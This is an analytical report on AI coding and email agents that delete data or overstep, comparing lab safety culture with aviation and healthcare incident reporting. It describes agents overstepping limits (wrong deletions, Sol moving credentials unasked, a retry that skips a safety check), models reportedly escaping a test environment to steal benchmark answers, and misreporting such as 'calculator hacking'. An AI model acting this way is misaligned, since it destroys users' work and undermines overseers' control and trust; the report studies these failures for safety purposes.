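Yue's conduct is a poor example of this, since she publicly called the accident a "rookie mistake" and didn't blame the software. The two company responses described earlier are more relevant. Meta said that people, not the agent, made the harmful changes after the forum post. This blames employees, the reverse of what Crawford described, but it leaves out who had decided what the agent could post. OpenAI's response is closer to Crawford's charge, because it attributed the Codex deletions to the model's "honest mistake" and pointed out that most of the affected users had the safeguards off. But OpenAI also investigated the deletions, explained the cause and changed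 the product, which is more than it needed to do if it only wanted to deflect blame.

### Meta's reported ban on OpenClaw

Yue had more warning than most users. On 12 February 2026, Fortune (2026) published security experts' concerns about OpenClaw, including that it might leak data or run commands its user never intended. Ben Seri, a co-founder of the security company Zafran, said it had no rules.

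Her employer, Meta, had reportedly gone further and banned the tool. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an entry dated 16 February in a monitor of AI incidents, lists Meta among the large technology companies that had done so over fears about privacy and unpredictable behaviour. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD doesn't present it as its official view, so it is weak evidence for the details. It doesn't establish when the ban began, which staff it covered, or whether it applied only to work machines.

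The reported ban probably came about a week before Yue's accident. Her agent was deleting mail from before 15 February, and Gizmodo dated her post to a weekend soon after Google launched Gemini 3.1, which points to 21 or 22 February.

Nothing indicates that Yue broke a company rule. She isn't known to have used a work computer, and the Gmail inbox was probably her own. A critic might still see weak safety habits in her decision to give access to her personal mail to a tool that her employer had reportedly judged too unpredictable. But a curious employee who respected the ban would also have tried the tool on a separate machine at home.

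### Private machines and laboratory policy

Defenders of the laboratories can reply that what researchers do at home isn't company policy. People are entitled to take risks with their own property, and someone who can restore deleted mail from the trash may sensibly accept a small risk of deletion. The same person might be far stricter with a production database. If Meta did ban OpenClaw at work while an employee tried it at home, the company was making this distinction.

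This reply answers anyone who cites the losses of Yue, Shlegeris or Shumer as evidence of how a laboratory protects its own systems. But it can't explain mishaps inside companies. Meta's forum accident involved an in-house agent and company data. Anthropic gives other examples, adapted from its internal log. In one, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to a colleague. In another, a safety check blocked a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

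Company test environments can fail too. In July 2026, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that OpenAI models had escaped from one and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal a benchmark's answers.

These cases show that agents inside laboratories have had enough access to cause trouble. The staff were not necessarily careless, because an engineer can follow every rule and still have an agent cancel the wrong job. The critics are right that the problem isn't confined to private machines, but the company cases are weaker evidence about anyone's habits than Shumer's use of full-access mode.

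### One person's lapse

Another fair objection is that one employee's mistake reveals little about the employer. Yue had taken precautions, including using a separate computer and running a trial on a test inbox. Her error was to assume that the software would enforce an instruction in the conversation. That was a serious misunderstanding for someone in her job, but it doesn't show that she was indifferent to risk, and it is almost no evidence of how Meta makes decisions.

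The objection is less effective against the broader claim about the field. If most comparably qualified people would have done what Yue did, she is not to blame under Johnston's test, but her mistake is then a common habit, which supports the critics. Defenders cannot call the lapse exceptional and also say that it could have happened to anyone. Willison's admission and the users with blanket rules suggest that it was not exceptional. However, Willison works independently and Anthropic's users are a very mixed group, so neither is good evidence of how safety researchers at the laboratories behave.

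The critics lack the kind of evidence about the laboratories that Diane Vaughan had about NASA. She could follow NASA's reviews from flight to flight and see engineers record the erosion, explain it and accept it. No laboratory has published the equivalent, which would be a record of successive internal decisions to keep or widen agents' access after known mishaps, with the reasons given each time. The normalisation of deviance describes well what Willison says about himself, but it remains a plausible guess about the laboratories.

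## The view that open accounts are how the field learns

Critics can cite Yue's and Shlegeris's accidents only because both chose to describe them. Shlegeris published his whole session log, and Yue posted a screenshot of her agent ignoring her. On a more generous reading, experts will make mistakes with any new tool, and a field stays safe if others hear about those mistakes early enough to avoid repeating them.

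The home-folder deletions are the best example. Shumer and other developers posted about their losses within days of each other, and OpenAI changed Codex the following month. OpenAI might have found the fault anyway through customer complaints, but anyone who read the posts could turn off full access weeks before the fix.

Yue's candour matters because she is Meta's director of alignment, and a junior researcher probably finds it easier to admit a mistake after someone so senior has done so. When the software developer Michael Kove asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a "rookie mistake", she replied "Rookie mistake tbh", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). Reason counts willingness to report one's own errors among the components of a safety culture.

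### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

People who hold this view often have aviation in mind, where reporting became systematic after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines, according to NASA's monthly safety newsletter, *CALLBACK* (2026). AOPA, an American pilots' association, adds that United had reported the incident, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, said it didn't know what to do with the information.

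The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 but soon decided that it shouldn't receive the reports itself, because it also punishes violations. NASA took over and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. Anyone can send in a report, though most come from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others who work in aviation.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't allow them to also work for the FAA or an airline. An analyst who finds something unclear can phone the reporter. The reporter's name and contact details are on a detachable ID strip on the form, which NASA date-stamps and returns without keeping a copy. Staff also remove other details that could identify anyone involved, and they destroy the original report after the analysis.

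The returned strip is the reporter's proof of having filed, which matters if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the terms. The agency won't use the NASA report as evidence, but it can still find that a violation took place. It then waives any fine or licence suspension if the reporter meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
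- It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The scheme does not cover crimes or accidents. If someone reports an accident, NASA passes the report, with the person's name still on it, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.

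NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026. The total has passed 2.3 million. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA has also sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, about one for every 280 reports.

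Many of the resulting fixes are small. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X on pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway. Another alert led the FAA to find that two charts showed different directions for a holding pattern. NASA says the reports also contributed considerably to the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight, and that they helped shape the training that teaches crews to work as a team.

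NASA is judging its own programme here, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. NASA also cannot order corrections, and its *ASRS Database Online* warns that the reports are unverified.

### Just culture, applied to two of the cases

The FAA's waiver separates inadvertent violations from deliberate ones. In healthcare, the just culture that Reason described has become a model with three categories of behaviour. David Marx, who helped to popularise it, described the categories in an interview with AHRQ, a US health research agency. Human error is inadvertent, like drifting above the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that increases risk, such as doing a task from memory. People often take such shortcuts because they believe the risk is negligible or worth taking. Reckless behaviour is consciously disregarding a substantial risk.

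According to *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, a paper on just culture in hospitals, managers should respond to human error by redesigning the system and to at-risk behaviour by coaching people, and may discipline people for recklessness. They should judge the behaviour and not only the outcome, so they shouldn't excuse a reckless choice because it happened to cause no harm.

Yue's accident involved both an error and a choice. She wrongly believed that the software would enforce a typed instruction, which counts as human error, and the remedy is a limit that the agent cannot skip. But she also chose to connect her real inbox and let the agent trash mail. She had taken some care, including, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, deleting every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. Someone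 consciously disregarding the risk would be unlikely to do that. She said that weeks of success had made her overconfident, which is close to a textbook description of at-risk behaviour. The appropriate response would be for a colleague to explain what a test on a small inbox can miss.

She probably broke no rule either, since the OpenClaw bans at Meta and other companies applied to work machines, according to Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*.

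Shlegeris made riskier choices. He told an agent with no approval step to keep going without him, although he understood better than most people why that could go wrong. That was at-risk behaviour, and letting the agent continue later because he was amused was closer to recklessness. In his defence, he believed the upgrade had succeeded, and the machine at risk was his own. His decision would be harder to defend if the desktop had held a colleague's only copy of something. At-risk behaviour still seems the better label, but because Shlegeris runs Redwood, any coaching would have to come from his peers or from readers of his log.

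Someone else could reasonably call that last decision reckless. This problem is central to *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. An imaginary prosecutor promises that people who have done nothing wrong have nothing to fear, and Dekker asks whether anyone can tell negligence from an honest mistake so easily. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, notes that people who knowingly break a rule are often disciplined even when everyone around them does the same. Inside a company, at least, a known person makes the judgement and can explain it, whereas every reader judges a researcher who posts on X.

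### Ridicule, blame and the willingness to report

Many readers judged Yue harshly. Elon Musk, whose own AI business competes with Meta's, posted a picture of someone handing a rifle to an ape, captioned "People giving OpenClaw root access to their entire life". Another user wrote "You can't make this up". Futurism ran Landymore's article under the label "Safety Last", and Landymore ended it by worrying that Yue might believe the agent's promise not to do it again.

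Evidence from aviation suggests that blame can reduce reporting even without punishment. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to stop because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but didn't punish them. Moxon wrote in Flight International that reports from Dutch controllers then fell by half. The figure comes from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which was then arguing for legal protection for controllers.

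Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes a 2001 law that made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. Reports of operational problems in flight rose by more than 75% over the next two years. But the law also made it illegal not to report, so the increase can't be credited to protection from blame alone.

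Medicine has more studies, though most rely on what staff say about themselves. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 110 of them and counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of adverse consequences was the most common barrier, with 161 mentions, compared with 110 for problems with the reporting process. Within the first group, fear of being judged came up 22 times, almost as often as fear of blame. These counts don't measure how strongly each fear deters people from reporting.

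The closest parallel to Yue's experience is blame from colleagues. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of studies on incident reporting, covers research in which 53% of nurses said co-workers had blamed them when an error occurred.

Publicity can frighten people who had no part in the original event. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, promptly reported a medication error that killed a patient. Her hospital fired her, and in 2022 a court convicted her of two felonies. Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses for *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*. All eight thought such publicity might affect whether nurses report errors promptly. The sample was small, the nurses were speculating, and a criminal conviction is far worse than being joked about on X for a day.

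Attempts to measure the benefit of reducing blame have been weak. Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *From blame to learning*, taught just culture to 70 head nurses at a hospital in Cairo. Afterwards, the average score for how often staff nurses reported errors rose from 1.45 to 2.30. But the study had no control group, and nurses filled in the questionnaires behind those scores with the researchers present. Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues (2026), in *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, reviewed 44 recent studies of how healthcare organisations treat staff after an incident. None of the studies measured the effect on later reporting as a main outcome.

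Ridicule therefore probably discourages some AI researchers from describing their mishaps, but nobody knows how many, because those who keep quiet leave no record. Shumer still posted about his deleted files less than five months after people had mocked Yue.

### What a public post lacks

Blame also affects what people put in their reports. For *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare, 2007), Dekker and Tom Laursen followed an anonymous organisation of 1,400 people for two years as it changed its reporting system. Under the old system, front-line staff reported incidents to their line managers, who typically responded with a reprimand or retraining. Staff confessed readily, because a quick admission of error ended the inquiry. One operator said he had not told the truth about an incident and that his manager had encouraged this.

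Under the new system, staff could report confidentially to a safety team of fellow operators. They filed more reports, with more useful detail, but gave being able to "make a difference" as their main reason, ahead of the lack of punishment. There is reason for some caution about this result, because it comes from a single organisation and Dekker and Laursen worked closely with its safety team.

"Rookie mistake tbh" reads like one of those quick confessions, because it blames the user and leaves little more to ask. But Yue also wondered whether she had missed one of the "be proactive" instructions, which she called "the part I haven't figured out yet".

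An analyst at ASRS could have phoned Yue about that. A specialist in agents would have wanted to see the remaining instruction files and the summary that compaction produced, and to know whether her messages telling the agent to stop reached the model. The analyst could also have searched for other users whose agents had lost instructions in the same way. Strangers asked Yue plenty of questions, but none of them had the job of finding the answers.

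A confidential report would also have removed her name and job title, and with them most of the joke. The technical lesson would have been the same for an unnamed user with a large inbox. But her name is why so many people heard about the risk. A public post can also be easier to check than a confidential report. Outsiders can check Shlegeris's log themselves, whereas NASA destroys the original confidential reports.

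The last difference is what happens after the report. The FAA says it will take corrective action "as necessary" on what it learns from ASRS, and NASA sends each alert to an organisation with the authority to act. The FAA's document doesn't have the force of law, so this duty is weaker than it sounds, but a public post creates no duty at all. OpenAI answered Shumer and fixed the fault, but it could have ignored him.

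### Small private losses and costly company ones

Even a generous reader might object that it is easy to be candid about lost email, and that admitting the mistake may have earned Yue some respect. A company that discloses a leak of customer data risks lawsuits and lost business. Meta may have learned a lot from its internal report on the forum accident, but other companies with similar agents had to learn about the accident from journalists. That may have given Meta the same advantage that United's pilots had over TWA's in 1974.

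The objection is too strong if it means that people admit only trivial losses. Landymore mentions a researcher in OpenAI's Codex group who said he had lost $450,000 when an OpenClaw agent gave the contents of its cryptocurrency wallet to a stranger who begged for money. That loss was personal, but Anthropic has also published an account of serious security incidents involving its own models, and brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to review them. One laboratory's disclosure doesn't show that others would do the same, and Anthropic chose what to publish first.

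In aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports of errors and near misses. Learning about the most serious failures doesn't depend on candour, because the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes whether or not anyone wants to talk. Posts by AI researchers can only do what the voluntary reports do, so the public learns most about the accidents that are easiest to admit.

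## The view that anecdotes say little about culture

Sceptics think it is a mistake to treat published accidents as evidence about the people and companies involved, as both the critics and their more generous opponents do. The sceptics argue that it is usually unclear what failed, that the accidents people hear about are an unrepresentative sample, and that nobody knows how many sessions pass without incident.

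### What failed at Amazon

A destructive command has several causes. The model proposes it, the harness runs it, the permissions allow it, and the user chose the task, the settings and how closely to supervise. A dispute between Amazon and the Financial Times shows how hard it can be to single out one cause.

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour outage after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. The newspaper reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, they said Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* adds that, according to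 employees, the AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and in both outages the engineers had skipped the second person's approval that such changes normally need.

Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error" and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role (a set of access rights) with broader permissions than expected. The company called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". In its public statement, Amazon said the disruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that the claim of a second event at AWS was "entirely false".

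The two sides agree on more than these quotations suggest. Amazon accepts that Kiro was involved, and its employees also complained about the permissions. The two sides mainly disagree about which condition to call the cause.

Amazon's explanation also leaves unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. A role determines what a command can reach, but a separate setting determines whether the agent asks for approval before running it. If Kiro asks by default, either the engineer approved the deletion or somebody had turned off the approval prompt, and Amazon's statements are consistent with both. Amazon also doesn't explain why the agent proposed deleting a live environment. An engineer with the same role could have deleted it by hand, but might have been less likely to choose to. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues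 blamed on AI tools*.

In March 2026, Amazon had a similar argument about outages on its shopping site. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI tools, and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In the same statement, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. One could blame the wiki, the tool or the engineer. Amazon blamed user error and its own systems, which had let the error spread further than it should have. Meta's forum accident could be blamed on different causes in much the same way.

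Experiments can separate causes that occur together in a real accident. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 500 harmless tasks that offered chances to overstep. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and an overeager agent also deletes the only copy of some production passwords. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in a harness called OpenHands and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code. In a set of 76 tasks in Claude Code, removing a passage from the prompt that spelled out what the user had authorised raised Sonnet's rate from 3.9% to 15.8%. An accident blamed on the model may therefore have been caused by the harness or the prompt.

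Even experiments can give unstable answers. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reports 10,000 further tests by much the same team, attributed 56% of the explained variation to the harness, 21% to the model and 23% to the way the two combined. But OpenHands, the most restrained harness in the first study, was the worst in this one, and Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 42.8% of its runs there. The new scoring also counted any file that the agent added or deleted without being asked, and the researchers steered the tests towards tasks where agents had already gone wrong. The ranking of harnesses can change even when researchers have a full record of every run, so a screenshot is unlikely to establish what went wrong in someone's inbox.

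### Which mishaps become public

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between a harm and a public incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit its definition. Sudden, dramatic and novel accidents get through most easily, especially when the victim speaks English and has the means to publicise the harm.

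An AI researcher's mishap is likely to pass nearly all of these filters. The researcher can tell that the agent was responsible, often has a log or a screenshot, and has followers who will share the story. Yue's job title was a large part of the story, and an accountant who lost the same emails would have struggled to interest a journalist. The number of AI specialists among the known cases therefore can't show that they are more careless than other users, who may be far more careless.

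People also find it easier to talk about a loss they have recovered from. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when it began destroying the live site, including a database with years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation did not distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and could offer other programmers a useful lesson, writing that he had "over-relied" on the agent. Someone who had permanently destroyed a client's records would have good reasons to keep quiet.

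Trivial mishaps are also missing from the public cases, because nobody writes an article about a deleted folder that its owner restored in a minute. It is therefore hard to say whether the public cases make agents look more or less dangerous than they are.

Incident databases have the same problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that the AI Incident Database relies on media reports, which favour surprising or controversial events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any other US-registered company in its sample except Alphabet, Google's parent, but warns that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI's position may reflect its many users and the press attention it receives.

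Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI increases the number of incidents people report, while individual incidents may attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. A drop in news stories about deleted home folders next year could mean that agents have become safer or only that the press covers such incidents less.

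### Stories without a denominator

Even a complete list of mishaps would give only a count, which must be divided by the amount of use to get a rate. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts combine how readily people report harm, how much they use the systems, and how often that use causes harm.

Their main example concerns people in the US who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, and found two for 2024 and 12 for 2025. From OpenAI's published figures and web traffic data, they estimated that the number of conversations with such failures rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. But the total number of conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from roughly 60% to 33%. These are rough estimates, based on the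 assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They still show how the number of incidents, and even the amount of harm, can rise while the failure rate falls.

Differences in disclosure also affect comparisons between laboratories. Suppose laboratory A has three times as many mishaps as laboratory B but discloses a third as large a share of them. Both will then have the same number of public stories.

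| One year (invented figures) | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Public stories | 3 | 3 |
| Share of mishaps made public | 10% | 30% |
| Actual mishaps | 30 | 10 |
| Mishaps that staff reported internally | 15 | 9 |
| Agent sessions | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Actual mishaps per 10,000 sessions | 1 | 2 |

An outsider who sees only the three stories from each laboratory has no reason to prefer either. If Laboratory A made 10% of its mishaps public and Laboratory B made 30% public, the stories imply 30 mishaps at A and 10 at B. A then looks three times as bad, but it also ran six times as many sessions, so its agents went wrong half as often.

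In practice, nobody, including the laboratories, would know the actual number of mishaps. They would know only how many their staff had reported, which is 0.5 per 10,000 sessions at A and 1.8 at B. B would look 3.6 times as bad as A, when its true rate is only twice as high, because its staff were more honest. They reported nine out of ten mishaps, while A's staff reported only half. A laboratory could correct for this by checking a random sample of its session records for unreported mishaps.

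Even the full table doesn't show which laboratory has the better safety culture. Laboratory A has the lower failure rate, but perhaps only because it gives its agents easier work. Laboratory B has the stronger reporting culture in Reason's sense and publishes a larger share of what its staff report (a third, compared with a fifth at A).

Outsiders usually have only the first row of this table. If they know only that a laboratory publishes between 5% and 50% of its mishaps, three published stories could mean anything from six mishaps to 60. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging near misses, and concludes that the most direct way to get the denominators is to work with the organisations that run the systems and use their private audit data.

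### What one case can establish

The sceptics are right that anecdotes can't show how often accidents happen, but a single well-documented accident can prove that a failure is possible, however many sessions went smoothly. Shlegeris's log, for example, has enough detail about the premature reboot for other programmers to check their own harnesses for the same flaw, even if it would rarely show up in testing.

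A case establishes more when it is well documented. Yue's screenshot shows that messages from a phone can fail to stop an agent, but not why they fail. The Kiro outage establishes even less about what caused it, because the public doesn't know whether anyone approved the deletion.

A single incident can still reveal a missing safeguard. At Amazon, one engineer working with an agent could take down a live service without a second person's approval. Amazon still denies that AI caused the outage, but says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A second reviewer can catch a bad deletion whether a person or an agent proposed it, so Amazon could fix the problem without settling who was at fault.

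The attribution argument can work against the sceptics. If the fault lay in the permissions, as Amazon says, the company controlled them and could have checked them, so outsiders can learn more about the organisation than they would from an unexplained error by a model. But misconfigured roles are weak evidence of a culture, since any large company probably has some. It would be better evidence if engineers really did skip the second approval in both outages, because Diane Vaughan's theory requires repeated departures from a standard. However, that claim comes from anonymous employees, and Amazon denies that the second AWS event happened. The remark that the outages were "foreseeable" would also be stronger evidence if someone had written it down beforehand.

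Documents about how a company makes decisions are more informative about its culture than its outages are. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro and was closely tracking adoption. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal note from March, obtained by CNBC, in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell acknowledged that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established. Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site, although Amazon denies adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The target and the note suggest that Amazon pushed its staff to use AI tools before it had worked out how to use them safely. Treadwell wrote the note because the site kept failing, and without those failures outsiders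 would probably never have seen it.

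## Does everyday use find risks that formal evaluations miss?

A laboratory can test how an agent behaves before releasing it. If those tests would have caught the same faults, the laboratory learns little from mishaps like Yue's and Shumer's. If not, people who use agents for real work are discovering things the laboratory needs to know, and how it responds to them is evidence about its safety culture.

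### What test environments leave out

Testers have to build an environment for the agent, and it is usually smaller and tidier than the real one. Yue's test inbox, for example, was probably too small to trigger compaction.

Long sessions also give an agent more chances to go wrong, even without compaction, because they contain more tool calls. Suppose each call has a one in 100,000 chance of deleting the wrong thing. That would happen in about one in 10,000 tests with ten calls each, but in about one in 200 working sessions with 500 calls each.

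Real workspaces contain other people's unfinished work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that destructive actions can be especially common when an agent cleans up or reverts files in a workspace that users or other agents are still changing. An agent alone in a test folder can delete too much without harming anyone, and the mistake may not count against it unless the tester has planted something it should leave alone.

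In real use, connections also drop, services go down, and files turn out not to be where the user said they were. An agent has little need to improvise when everything works as expected. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) say that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

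Even a perfect copy of real work would miss rare faults if testers ran it too few times. If a fault has probability *p* in each session, and sessions are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, this gives:

| Sessions | Chance of seeing the fault at least once | Expected occurrences |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
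| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 |

A tester would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this fault. A popular product passes that number through ordinary use.

Everyday use detects fewer failures than the table suggests, though, because somebody has to notice each failure and report it. If one in ten affected users does so, a million sessions produce only one report, although ten users have lost something.

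Testers can also do much better than the table shows if they know where to look. Suppose an agent deletes the real home folder only in sessions where it sets up a temporary one. If that setup happens in one session in 10,000 and leads to a deletion one time in ten, the overall rate is one in 100,000, but 100 tests of the setup would produce about ten deletions. So everyday use is better for finding faults that nobody has thought of, but planned tests are better once someone knows roughly what to look for.

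### GPT-5.6 Sol's score for destructive actions

GPT-5.6 Sol is the best case for comparing formal evaluations with everyday use. OpenAI published a planned test of the model's destructive behaviour along with evidence from use inside the company, and outside users began losing files soon after the release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the planned test, in which the company places user changes and data in the task environment and measures whether the model can do its job without overwriting them. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Both models scored 0.44 on a stricter measure that also requires completing the task correctly. OpenAI concluded that Sol "remains strong at avoiding data overwrites".

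OpenAI chose a reassuring description of the scores, but they can also be read as worrying. If they are shares of trials, failures rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about two-fifths. Without the number of trials, it is impossible to know whether the rise is more than noise, but the planned test did point in the same direction as the evidence from everyday use. Neither score predicts the failure rate in ordinary work, because the planted data makes the tasks unusually risky.

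OpenAI had also changed how it discouraged its models from overwriting. It had tested and released earlier models with extra prompt instructions against it. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting even without those instructions, while also making them more autonomous.

A model could do well on this test and still delete a home folder, because the test only measures whether the model overwrites planted changes. In April, OpenAI had a more relevant test, which asked models to undo their own changes after a long session while preserving the user's work. GPT-5.5 scored 0.57 for preserving that work, slightly above the 0.53 of its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The trials were deliberately difficult, but they show that OpenAI knew cleanup was hard for its models. The section on destructive actions in the GPT-5.6 card gives no scores for this test.

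### Turning past use into a test

OpenAI's other evidence came partly from deployment simulation, which uses records of past use to predict how a new model will behave. The procedure Williams and colleagues describe for a chatbot is fairly simple. OpenAI takes a random sample of real conversations with an existing model and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after a user message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share that fail becomes the forecast. An automated audit looks for misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. After release, OpenAI can grade real conversations the same way to check the forecast.

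Agents are harder to simulate because their next step usually depends on something outside the conversation, such as a list of the files in a folder. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that OpenAI wants to forecast, so another model, called the tool simulator, supplies this information instead. The simulator has the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. It can run many commands on the copy of the code and return the real output, but it has to generate plausible output for the rest.

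To evaluate Sol, OpenAI took sessions in which its staff had used GPT-5.5 or an unfinished version of Sol, and continued each one once with GPT-5.5 and once with Sol, so both models faced the same situations. A monitor (another model) rated the severity of the results from 0 to 4, based mainly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Severity 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or switching off a monitoring system.

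In simulation, Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its staff's real work with Sol. The two results are more convincing together than alone. Staff may give a more capable model harder work, which would make it look worse in real use, but the simulation gives both models the same work. The real sessions, in turn, avoid the simulation's partly invented surroundings.

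One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the accidents described earlier. A user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a shared server). Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed worktrees (separate working copies of a code repository). It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost, and stopped after the user objected. The objection suggests this was a real session, because the simulation regenerates only the model's side of a conversation.

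In another example, a job couldn't read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the work running but had not authorised it to move credentials. In both episodes, something failed and Sol improvised when it should have asked. A test in which every machine name is correct would not reveal this behaviour.

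### How far to trust the simulation

OpenAI tested the realism of its simulated agent sessions by showing Sol the real and simulated versions and asking it to pick the real one. Sol picked the simulated version 42% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the simulated sessions were hard to recognise but not indistinguishable from the real ones. Williams and colleagues, using earlier models and about 120,000 staff sessions, had reached 49.5%, up from 11.6% when the simulator had none of its extra information.

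However, a session that looks real can still be a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT conversations. One was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and say they have since fixed the main suspected difference.

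Compared with assuming that nothing would change from one model to the next, the simulation gave better forecasts in only 11 of the 20 categories and was no better on average. It was more useful when behaviour did change, giving better forecasts in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Simulation compares more favourably with planned tests. OpenAI keeps sets of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which its models misbehaved. For kinds of prohibited content whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, scores on these prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the simulation did so 92% of the time. Both methods used real prompts, but OpenAI had picked the difficult ones because they caused trouble for older models, while the simulation sampled what people ordinarily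 ask. A collection of real past failures can be a poor guide to how the next model will behave.

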